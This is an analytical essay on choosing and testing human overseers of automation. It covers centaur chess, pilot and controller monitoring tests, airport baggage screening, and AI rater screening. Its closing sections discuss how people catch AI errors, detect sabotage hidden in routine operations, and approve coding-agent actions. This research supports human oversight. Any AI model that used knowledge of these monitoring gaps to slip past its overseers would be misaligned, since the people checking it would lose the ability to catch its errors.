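In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners say they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed about. Each of them explored different lines, and when one of them found something promising, they compared how two engines, Shredder and Fritz, evaluated it. They say they knew how each engine judged certain types of position. They also tried to look past the engines' horizon, the depth at which an engine stops searching.

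The amateurs sometimes overrode the engines. On move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The amateurs moved their queen instead, because their opponent's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and the queen move would force him to put his own queen on a bad square to do it.

The winner of the fifth PAL/CSS tournament, a Danish mathematician, relied on a single engine whose weaknesses he knew well. One of his games seemed headed for a draw. He knew that engines misjudged endings with only kings and pawns when these were still many moves away, so he searched for a way to reach one and found a surprising rook check that won. He could do this without calculating better than the engine because he knew what kind of mistake it was likely to make and which lines to have it analyze.

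Centaurs also missed errors. Comparing engines helps only if at least one of them finds the mistake in time. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a game in which a player could have continued his attack with a queen check. He trusted several engines that rated the check as no better than a draw, so he simplified the position and drew. The check was in fact winning. In later tests, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find it, while Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a tiny advantage.

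### Does chess rating predict success with an engine?

The strongest claim that skill with an engine is separate from solo skill comes from Krakowski, Luger and Raisch's *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023). They collected the results of every official centaur and engine tournament up to 2017 and found 112 players who also had records in ordinary chess. In the engine tournaments, people chose and tuned the engines but did not intervene during games. The main analysis covered 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games.

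In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, a higher rating had no detectable effect on winning, but it lowered the chance of losing by about 0.01 percentage points per rating point. Krakowski and colleagues call this negligible, but it amounts to nearly two percentage points for a 183-point difference.

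Earlier results with engines predicted success better. A player whose record in centaur games was one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win the next one. The researchers also found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computing or data science, and the six with official chess ratings averaged only 1994.

The centaur sample is reasonably large, but the finding that better chess players did worse in engine tournaments comes from only 84 games and narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis also compares each player with himself at different times, so it tests whether someone gets better with engines as his own rating rises. It doesn't test whether highly rated players do better than low-rated ones, which is what an employer needs to know.

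Selective entry is a more serious problem. Suppose that chess skill and skill with engines both help in freestyle tournaments, and that people enter only if they expect to do well. A weak chess player will then enter only if he is unusually good with engines, while a grandmaster may enter without being good with them. Among those who enter, chess skill can look useless even if it helps. The mix of entrants did change, with the average rating in centaur tournaments falling from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues found the same results in the games from 2005 to 2008, before most of this decline, so the decline is unlikely to explain them. But selective entry still could, because players chose whether to enter from the beginning.

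Equipment and preparation could also explain why the same players kept winning. Krakowski and colleagues accounted for the engines' ratings in some analyses, and the ratings had no detectable effect on results. But they did not control for the speed of players' computers, which varied widely. In the 2014 event that Nickel describes, many players used ordinary four-core machines, while one had two processors with 20 cores each. Controlling for the number of official freestyle games each player had played made no difference, but that count would leave out all 10,000 of Stephen's practice games.

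The winners' backgrounds are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the losers had also studied computing. Some winning teams also had plenty of chess expertise. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won with his wife Iweta, an International Master and an expert on the opening they needed.

On balance, the study shows that chess rating was a poor guide to success among people who chose to play freestyle, but not that an employer choosing from a wider group could ignore solo skill. The separate ability the study found also includes choosing engines, preparing openings and managing the clock, so skill at overriding may be only a small part of it.

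### Whether the same players kept winning

Success in freestyle chess seemed to last. Rajlich won the third PAL/CSS tournament in 2006 and the sixth in 2007. ChessBase reported that Cramton, one of the 2005 winners, qualified for the final of the eighth under a new name. Anson Williams won the seventh tournament in 2007. Seven years later, when players were using different engines, his team won the Freestyle Battle, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

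Williams's record is a rare sign that skill with one AI system can carry over to its successors. The laboratory experiments did not test this. But he had helpers, and nobody has separated the effect of his decisions during games from that of his preparation. Single tournaments were also unpredictable. Nickel notes in *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* that the pair who won the fourth final had placed tenth in the preliminaries.

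### Judging the moves instead of the results

Results depend on the opponent and on luck, so Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, examined the moves themselves. They had Rybka 3 evaluate the reasonable moves in each position. A statistical model then converted the players' choices into a rating, based on how often they departed from the engine's preferred move and how much worse their moves were.

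| | All moves | First 60 moves of each game |
|---|---|---|
| **Freestyle finals, 2007–08** | 3106 | 3112 |
| **Engines alone, 2007–08** | 2985 | 3056 |
| **Engines alone, 2013** | 3083 | 3096 |

Over all moves, the freestyle finalists were 121 points better than engines of the same period, which would give them an expected score of about 67% against those engines. But the engines played much longer games, and counting only the first 60 moves cuts the lead to 56 points, or an expected score of about 58%. By 2013, engines playing alone had almost caught up with the earlier centaurs, and the remaining gap was well within the margin of error.

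The comparison was not exact. Each engine ran on a single core of an ordinary computer, whereas freestyle teams could use several machines. But the engines had more time to calculate.

Judging moves with Rybka 3 may also have favored the centaurs, many of whom had used earlier versions of it. Regan therefore repeated the comparison with a different engine, Stockfish 4, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He ranked 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines from the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for the smallest average error.

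The style of the games may explain the difference. Regan and colleagues found that centaurs steered games toward forcing positions, in which only one move is good. Any strong player will find the engine's preferred move more often in such positions, so a high rate of agreement does not necessarily show better judgment.

### Choosing between two players without being the best player

A centaur does many things besides overriding. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) isolated the choice between a human's move and a machine's by replacing the human with software. Their simulated team paired Maia, a program trained to play like a person rated about 1900, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked one of them.

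The researchers began with a version of Leela about as strong as Maia. They tried several managers over 1,000 games against another engine, counting a draw as half a win.

| How the team chose when Maia and Leela disagreed | Score |
|---|---|
| Always Maia | 40.0% |
| Always Leela | 35.2% |
| Chess expert, shallow search | 47.8% |
| Chess expert, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Manager trained on game results | 54.4% |
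| Oracle | 79.9% |

The chess expert was a version of Stockfish that compared the two moves and chose the one it rated higher. At its deepest setting it would have scored 94.2% playing alone, yet as a manager it never raised the team's score above 50.1%. The trained manager did better, although it was given only the position and not the two moves. It had learned from the results of earlier games whose move to choose in similar positions.

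The expert erred by evaluating each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose a sacrifice wins 90% of the time if the expert continues, but only 40% if Maia and Leela take over. A quieter move wins 70% of the time for the expert and 55% for the team. The expert would choose the sacrifice, while a manager who knew the team would choose the quieter move and win more often.

The trained manager still needed some knowledge of chess. An analysis of its network showed that it relied more on information about pieces under attack than about other pieces, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. It also used complicated combinations of features. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained a simpler manager that could only add up features such as the number of pieces and available moves, and it always chose the same player. A centaur's rule of thumb, such as distrusting the engine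 in pawn endings, may therefore capture only a little of what matters in deciding when to override it.

The manager's advantage disappeared when the researchers made Leela stronger. With a moderately stronger Leela, the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, but by less than the chess expert did. With the two strongest versions, neither manager helped. The oracle, which could simulate how each choice would turn out, still achieved large gains. Maia's moves could improve the result, but only in a few important positions, which the other managers could not identify.

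The experiment supports the idea that knowing when to rely on each partner is a different skill from being good at the task, at least when the partners are about equally strong. But no people took part, and each manager learned about one pair of players and one opponent. The oracle also knew how that opponent would reply, so no real overseer could expect to match it.

### How the human contribution shrank

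Engines playing alone were already strong competitors by 2007. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine with no human help won a qualifier with 112 entrants but came sixth in the final.

By 2014, the centaurs' lead was small. After 18 of the Freestyle Battle's 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines, of which the centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. The centaurs scored 56%, but they had played White more often, and White has an advantage because it moves first. Giving the two colors equal weight reduces the score to about 54%, which could easily be chance. In a preliminary analysis, Regan and colleagues also found no clear sign that the players in this event improved on the best engines alone.

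The centaurs' remaining advantage came largely from the opening. They scored 20 of their 24 wins with White, and Nickel concluded that their edge almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, one of the leading players, prepared for an engine that played automatically. The engine had lost with a particular defense in an earlier round, so Alcala expected it to play the same defense again and prepared for that.

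In a $20,000 event in 2017, most games were draws. An unofficial table of the first 20 rounds, by a participant who calls himself Ozymandias, had two engine entries on 11.5 points and the best centaurs on 11, though he warned that the records of who was playing as a centaur were unreliable (*IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). In a discussion after the event, he still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by too little to matter any more (*$20,000 ICUC*). Another player insisted that he could do better as a centaur by choosing aggressive moves that engines undervalued. A third pointed out that when almost every game is a draw, mouse slips and lost connections start to decide the standings.

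Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute, because they have days to think about a move. Many also consult engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) recalls a win from an earlier period that began with a new idea on move 12. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position a month later and played something else. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which promotes a database of such games, says that people still research openings with engines rather than leaving all the research to them. But one of the players in the 2017 discussion, who also played correspondence chess, said it had a similar problem with draws. A correspondence player can copy a strong engine's moves and rarely lose, so a good record no longer shows that the person contributed anything.

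### Can a skill be real and lose its value?

Gwern, a writer quoted by avturchin on the forum LessWrong, argues that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade and that the human was bound to become a liability. The timing is roughly right if the era began in 1998 and ended soon after the last PAL/CSS tournament in 2008. The evidence that the human became a liability is weaker, since centaurs were still about level with engines in 2017.

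A person can start to lower a centaur's score without getting any worse at overriding. Suppose the person's good overrides turn a draw into a win once in 50 games, while their mouse slips turn a draw into a loss once in 40. The overrides gain 0.01 points per game, but the slips lose 0.0125, so the engine would do better alone. Ten years earlier, the same person might have found a useful override in every fifth game and gained eight times as many points as the slips lost.

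Knowledge of one engine's weaknesses can also go out of date. A player who still distrusts engines in distant pawn endings after programmers fix the problem will make false overrides. Someone who quickly learns the weaknesses of each new engine has a more durable skill, and Williams's victories seven years apart suggest that such people may exist. But even this skill helps only if the engine has weaknesses the player can find during a game.

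Chess may be an extreme case because the engine sees the whole board and the goal never changes. The human in a centaur team has almost no information that the engine lacks, except perhaps about the opponent. The better bail judges, by contrast, seemed to benefit from details in a written report that the algorithm ignored. Those details would have remained useful even alongside a more accurate algorithm, unless it could use them too. The loss of value in chess is therefore most relevant to jobs where the AI already has all the overseer's information.

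## Selection tests in aviation and baggage screening

Freestyle chess players decided for themselves whether to enter, but airlines, air traffic control agencies and airports have to select from large numbers of applicants for jobs in which much of the work is watching machines.

In July 2009, a Boeing 737 was about to land at Calgary with its autopilot off but its autothrottle, which controls engine power, still on. About 150 feet above the ground, the first officer, who had kept a hand on the throttles, felt them move back when the plane still needed power. The first officer switched the autothrottle off, added power by hand and landed safely. *Monitoring Matters* (2013), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, also describes a 737 whose autothrottle disconnected on approach to Bournemouth in 2007. A red light flashed for about a minute, but neither pilot reacted. The plane lost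 too much speed and stalled before the crew regained control.

The pilots' main error at Bournemouth was failing to notice what the automation was doing, rather than misjudging it. Most aviation research on selection concerns noticing, which comes before any decision to override.

### The German monitoring test

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tests applicants for pilot training at Lufthansa and for controller training at DFS, Germany's air traffic control company. Its psychologists expected both jobs to involve more supervision of automation, so they developed the Monitoring Test (MonT).

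Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues describe an early version in *Identifying Operators Monitoring Appropriately*. The screen shows two airports, each with one area for arriving planes and another for departing planes. Each area displays its target and actual number of planes. The operator clicks buttons to release planes onto one-way routes of differing speed and capacity, and tries to match every actual number to its target. Occasionally a plane strays, and the operator has to switch to a second screen to correct its course. The task requires no experience of flying or air traffic control.

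*How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers* (Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder, 2012) reports on ninety applicants aged 17 to 26 who worked through four scenarios. In each one, they watched the automation run the traffic while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and then ran the traffic themselves. To score the recordings, the researchers decided in advance which parts of the screen mattered at each moment. If the automation was about to release planes onto a route, for example, a good observer would look at that route beforehand, watch the release and then check the result.

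The main score was the share of a person's fixations (brief pauses of the eye) that fell on the relevant areas. The score for manual control was the average gap between the actual and target numbers of planes. A smaller gap is better, so a negative correlation means that people who looked more at the relevant areas also tended to be better at manual control.

| Gaze measure | Correlation with error in manual control | Variation explained |
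|---|---|---|
| **Share of fixations on relevant areas, whole watching phase** | −0.214 | 4.6% |
| **Share of fixations on relevant areas while the automation was acting** | −0.296 | 8.8% |
| **Time spent looking at relevant areas while the screen was frozen at the start** | −0.332 | 11.0% |

These relationships are weak. With 90 people, the true correlation behind the first figure could be anywhere from about −0.01 to −0.40. If it is −0.214 and an employer hired the half who watched best, about 57% of those hired would also be in the better half at manual control, compared with 50% if the employer hired at random. The other two correlations are stronger, but the researchers examined several gaze measures in several phases, which made it more likely that some correlations would look strong by chance.

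Two of the test's four scenarios were also of little use for comparing people, because the first was too easy and the fourth too hard. The researchers therefore based their main results on the second and third.

### Does monitoring deserve its own test?

In *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff concluded from the same 90 applicants that it is useful and important to measure monitoring separately. In effect, they claimed incremental validity. The applicants' scores on DLR's ordinary ability tests had no substantial or consistent relationship with manual control, whereas their gaze scores did.

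But the gaze scores overlapped with the attention tests DLR already used. In the two usable scenarios, they correlated at 0.36 and 0.54 with a mental arithmetic test that requires concentration, and at 0.25 and 0.42 with another concentration test. At the correlation of 0.54, the gaze score and the arithmetic test shared 29% of their variation, six times as much as the gaze score shared with manual control.

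Correlations with two memory tests ranged from 0.18 to 0.27, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a role for memory, because the results apparently come from only about 40 or 50 of the 90 people. With all 90, a correlation of 0.27 would have been significant. In a group of 40 or 50, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.27 for a memory test and 0.36 for an attention test.

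Personality had small effects. Bruder and her colleagues compared the 30 best watchers with the 30 worst and found that the best were more conscientious and less tolerant of ambiguity. People who were less tolerant of ambiguity were also slightly better at manual control (a correlation of about 0.25). A single questionnaire scale, which doesn't require an eye tracker, therefore predicted manual control about as well as the main gaze score did.

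The most serious objection is that the outcome the researchers were trying to predict didn't involve catching the automation's errors. They told applicants that the automation controlled the traffic ideally, and it never failed while the applicants were watching. The applicants also had no way to make a false override. The test measured how well people learned a system by watching it and then took over. That skill matters when a controller's automation shuts down, but someone who accepts anything a machine does could score very well and still miss automation that keeps running and sends planes to the wrong place.

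Even the link between monitoring and manual control may not reflect a distinct monitoring skill. Hasse and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities could have influenced both. For example, someone who grasps rules quickly might know where to look and also control the traffic well. The researchers tried to account for general ability by subtracting a baseline measure from the manual scores when the two were correlated.

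DLR tested applicants regardless of whether they later passed selection, so the study usefully included weak candidates as well as strong ones. However, the applicants knew their results would not affect their applications, and people may watch a screen differently when a job depends on it.

### Versions in which the automation fails

DLR later added failures to the test. In *What the eyes reveal*, Bruder and Hasse (2020) recorded the eye movements of 101 people as they monitored a system that failed at irregular intervals. When people caught a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during the failure. Eye movements correctly predicted about 75.6% of the detections.

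That percentage is hard to judge by itself, because a rule that predicted people would catch every failure would get 100% of the detections right and all the misses wrong. The result also distinguishes caught failures from missed ones, but not necessarily good overseers from bad ones, because the same person might be looking in the right place for one failure and the wrong place for the next.

Once a test includes failures, an employer can count how many each applicant catches. Eye tracking can still help explain why someone missed one. A person who never looked at the faulty display needs different training from a person who looked at it and saw nothing wrong. But the CAA warns that only an outcome, not eye tracking, can establish whether a pilot has processed what is on a display.

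The most extensive work with the newer version is a dissertation by Barzantny (2024), *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*. In three studies, people with no experience of air traffic control monitored up to three automated airspaces at once and detected 83% of failures on average. They improved with practice, mainly early on. In a study of 139 people, highlighting the relevant information on the screen increased the benefit of practice more than teaching an attention strategy did.

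These results strongly support training and better displays. They also complicate selection, because an applicant who has practiced a similar test will have an advantage over one who hasn't. A long practice period before scoring begins would reduce this problem.

Barzantny also retested 19 people after an average of four months and found little or no significant change in performance. This is encouraging, and few of the studies of overriding an AI retested people after months. However, a stable average doesn't prove that the same people did well both times, since some could have improved while others got worse. Even if the two sets of scores had correlated at 0.70, the 95% confidence interval with 19 people would run from about 0.36 to 0.88.

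### Attention, memory and the kind of failure

Standard tests of attention and memory may predict part of what a monitoring test measures. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions. They reacted more slowly to the second of two consecutive failures, perhaps because they were still occupied with the first. People with better working memory (the ability to hold and use information over a short time) and better sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure and had a larger advantage on the second.

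An employer could therefore learn something from ordinary cognitive tests, especially for jobs where several things can go wrong at once. But reacting quickly to a failure is different from deciding correctly whether there is one. A person who reacted quickly to everything would also intervene when the automation was right.

People also catch some failures much more easily than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures of either kind when they were busier. The mammography readers showed a similar pattern. Misses are harder to catch because, unlike false alarms, they don't direct a person's attention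 to something they can check.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored its systems for malfunctions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. A recruitment test in which the automation fails in frequent, obvious bursts could therefore keep applicants more alert than a steady, usually reliable system would.

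### Questionnaires about complacency

Asking applicants how closely they watch automated systems would be far cheaper. The best-known questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, dates from 1993. Its developers gave the original version to 139 undergraduates, according to the research organization MITRE (2021). One item is about whether people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers.

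Someone can agree that cash machines save time and still check their balance carefully. *Automation induced complacency potential* argues more broadly that the old scale mainly measures trust in various technologies, while researchers now think of complacency as failing to monitor automation closely enough when other work competes for attention. Many studies have found correlations between scores on the old scale and outcomes such as task performance or error detection, but these studies often combined the scale's four factors into one score. The scale also refers to technologies that few people still use.

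The researchers wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people online. The items about monitoring predicted hypothetical complacency, but those about using automation to reduce workload did not. Hypothetical complacency was itself based on what people said they would do, however, so someone who misjudged their own habits would make the same mistake on both the new items and the complacency measure.

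Attitudes to technology were less useful when DLR measured behavior. The 90 applicants completed a different complacency questionnaire, which covered trust in technology, skepticism, enthusiasm, and feeling in control when using it. The best and worst watchers did not differ on these scales. Applicants who want the job will also know to say that they check automated systems often, so a questionnaire may work worse in recruitment than in research.

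### What a mature selection programme looks like

DLR's ordinary selection of air traffic controllers shows how much evidence a good programme requires. *Validating ATCO Selection and Training* (Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues, 2024) followed 603 people who passed selection and began training with DFS. Over about the same period, DLR tested 13,133 applicants and recommended 6% of them.

Applicants first take 11 cognitive tests of memory, attention, speed and spatial ability. Their reliability (Cronbach's alpha) ranges from 0.76 to 0.98. Applicants who pass move on to two work samples. In one, they guide several planes through an airspace while solving tasks they hear through headphones or speakers, and an observer gives them feedback, as an instructor would. Team exercises, an English exam and an interview follow.

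| Stage of selection | Predicted performance in initial training | Predicted performance with live traffic | Predicted passing the whole course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive tests** | Yes | No | No |
| **Work samples** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Interview** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cognitive tests were reliable but had no systematic relationship with later job performance or with passing the course, so good reliability is not enough. The work samples, which most resemble the job, did better. The interview also did well, but the interviewers already knew the results of the earlier stages, so some of its success is due to the other tests.

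The cognitive tests may predict success better than the table suggests, because the study included only people who had already passed them. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with success among all applicants, and an agency accepts only the top 6% of scorers. Among those accepted, the correlation would be only about 0.22, because their scores are all similar. A company that checks its test only on the people it hired will underestimate the test for the same reason.

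None of the stages was a separate monitoring test. The attention tests cover vigilance, and the traffic simulation requires applicants to monitor a changing situation, but they direct the planes themselves instead of supervising a machine that does it. The researchers were still developing MonT when the 603 trainees went through selection between 2008 and 2013, so its absence isn't evidence that DLR tried it and rejected it. Two of MonT's developers, Hasse and Grasshoff, also worked on the validation study. Seemüller and colleagues say that automation and collaboration with AI may change the abilities controllers need, and that new selection tests could measure those abilities.

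But validating such a test in the same way would take a long time. The last of the 603 finished training in 2018, ten years after the first had applied, and the report appeared six years later. An AI system would change many times before an employer knew whether the test worked.

Pilot selection has had a similar gap. The CAA examined PILAPT and COMPASS, two tests that airlines commonly used in 2013, and found that both measured monitoring under a high workload. Neither measured whether a pilot would stay vigilant when little was happening, as on many automated flights. For pilots already in training, the CAA recommended simulator sessions with subtle failures that set off no warning, such as an autopilot that doesn't level off at the chosen altitude or a display that shows the wrong mode. Instructors can then see who notices the failure, which is much closer to a test of overriding than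 having pilots watch automation that works perfectly.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports can test baggage screeners during their normal work. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine's software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's real bag. The software then displays a message that the weapon was fictional if the screener reported it, or that they missed one if they didn't. The fictional weapons have the same purpose as seeded errors in AI oversight.

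If a screener sees three fictional weapons per shift and detects 80% of them, the standard error of the detection rate is about 5 percentage points after a month of 20 shifts and about 1.5 after a year of 240. A month of data is enough to identify a screener who is doing very badly, and a year of data is enough to compare most colleagues. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommends pooling large amounts of data before judging individuals. It also recommends using a large, representative library of weapons and accounting for each image's difficulty. A knife seen edge-on beneath a laptop is much harder to find than a pistol lying flat among clothes.

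False alarms are harder to score. When a screener flags a bag that contains no fictional weapon, the software can't determine whether the screener was wrong or had good reason to want the bag searched. Detection rates alone would favor a screener who sends nearly every bag for a search.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss something if they seldom find it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

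Wolfe and colleagues found in later experiments that this effect came from a change in threshold, not in discrimination. An increase in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to raising the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. A false alarm rate of 5% would then fall to about 0.5%. A higher threshold suits rare targets when all mistakes are equally bad, but it is dangerous at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

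Training also changed the threshold. Short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Threat image projection might have some of the same benefit, because it shows screeners weapons more often and tells them what they missed.

An employer who puts weapons in half of the test bags can quickly measure how well applicants distinguish weapons from harmless items, but because of the rare-target effect, they will probably catch a smaller share of weapons at the checkpoint. The ranking of applicants could also change if some people's thresholds for reporting a weapon rise more than others' when weapons become rare.

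### Testing screeners before hiring them

Swiss researchers developed the X-Ray Object Recognition Test to assess untrained applicants. It uses only guns and knives, which everyone recognizes, and varies their angle, how far other objects cover them and how cluttered the bag is. It therefore measures how well applicants interpret difficult images more than how much they know about unusual weapons, which new screeners can learn.

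*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) provides the best evidence that a short test can predict performance at a checkpoint. American screening officers searched 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet. Those who did better were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint, so the differences between screeners were stable enough to appear in both settings. But the participants already had the job, and experience may have helped some of them do well on both. A study that tested applicants and followed them into work would be more convincing.

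These tests measure solo skill, since the screener has to find the weapon without a machine's help. Some X-ray machines also mark suspected explosives automatically, and a screener who excels at finding weapons alone may still search less carefully when the machine marks nothing. To find out, an airport would have to insert fictional threats that the machine fails to mark, and count how often screeners correctly clear harmless objects that it does mark.

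## How AI developers choose human overseers now

People who oversee AI models rarely get feedback as quickly or clearly as airport screeners, who find out within seconds whether they missed a simulated weapon. AI overseers do four main jobs.

| Job | What the person sees | What an override does | What can reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating answers for training** | A prompt and one or more AI answers, sometimes with another AI's assessment | Changes a label that developers use to train or evaluate a model | A trusted label for the same answer, if one exists |
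| **Reviewing flagged conversations** | A conversation that software has marked as a possible breach of the rules | Dismisses the alarm | A second review, or an appeal by the user |
| **Checking AI-written code** | A proposed change, often with test results and automated comments | Sends the change back or rejects it | Bugs, but only if the change goes in |
| **Approving an agent's actions** | A command or a plan | Stops the action | Damage, but only if the action goes ahead |

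In the last two jobs, employers may discover missed errors but usually don't discover false overrides. A programmer who blocks a harmless command never sees that it would have been fine. People who review flagged conversations, by contrast, never see the harmful ones that the software failed to flag. So an employer's ordinary records will seldom contain both rates needed to calculate d′.

### Agreement with the developer's labels

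*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of rater screening. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI answers, and researchers measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers' own labels. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on each labeling task and a writing grade of 6 out of 7.

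This test selected people who shared OpenAI's view of a good answer. That is sensible, since raters with other standards would train the model to meet those instead. But the screening did not obviously make raters more consistent. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the test agreed about 77% of the time.

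High agreement with the developer's labels also doesn't show that a candidate can catch an AI's errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) describes a fact-checking AI at Google DeepMind that was right about 87.7% of sentences. A candidate who copied all its verdicts would easily pass a 75% agreement cutoff without catching any errors. The average person working alone was right 75.1% of the time and would barely pass. To measure skill at overriding, a developer has to show candidates an AI's verdicts and score them separately on the right and wrong ones.

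DeepMind recruited its raters through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies, from a pool filtered for general competency but not for skill at checking facts. The researchers had a trusted label for every sentence, so they could in principle have scored each rater. But their first analysis used at most 28 ratings per person, and a random set of 28 sentences would contain only three or four of the AI's errors.

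### When to ask a person, and what to show them

Jain and colleagues instead looked for better ways to divide the work between raters and the AI. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checking AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They used its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of runs that reached that verdict as its confidence.

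In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without help. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, well below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave overall accuracy of 89.3%, 1.6 points better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the gain, although a range of other cutoffs also raised accuracy.

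Under this system, a formula determines when to override the AI, and the raters need only be good at checking facts. However, the formula can't help when the AI is confidently wrong. The AI made about 236 errors. About 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and nobody checked the other 125.

The researchers then gave new groups of raters different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Some saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting each rating that contradicted the AI as an override, d′ was about 1.2 with this help and about 0.85 without it. These raters never saw the AI's verdict, so the help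 probably made them better at checking facts rather than at judging the AI.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so they gained no significant accuracy overall. Also showing the AI's confidence did not prevent this over-reliance. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. These neither helped nor harmed accuracy, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored them.

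Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority view of raters who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. If a developer tests raters once and never changes the kind of help they receive, that help could therefore start to make their work worse as they improve.

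It is unclear how far these gains extend beyond fact-checking. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried similar methods in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using 1,886 problems that included expert knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the test problems correctly, and the best combination of AI and human answers reached 69.3%. The researchers note that their study was much too small to detect such a difference reliably. Even a perfect choice between the AI and human answers on every problem would have added only 8.9 percentage points, because people and the AI often failed on the same problems.

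Showing people the AI's two most likely answers on problems where its confidence was low raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right. When the main answer was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from accepting good suggestions. People also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was right.

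The deception problems are the most relevant to reviewing flagged conversations. The AI's confidence on these problems did not indicate whether it was right, so a confidence cutoff could not direct its mistakes to people. But people and the AI noticed different things. In one set of problems, people spotted warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

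When the researchers had the AI break these problems into smaller questions for people to answer, accuracy fell to zero. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might produce questions about gardening but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive, so the overseers answering them couldn't catch any deception.

### Approving an agent's actions

Developers have published much more about how people approve agents' actions than about how developers select those people. Most approvers are customers using the product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and that people stopped paying close attention after many requests.

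Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent stopping.) Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to stepping in when they saw a problem.

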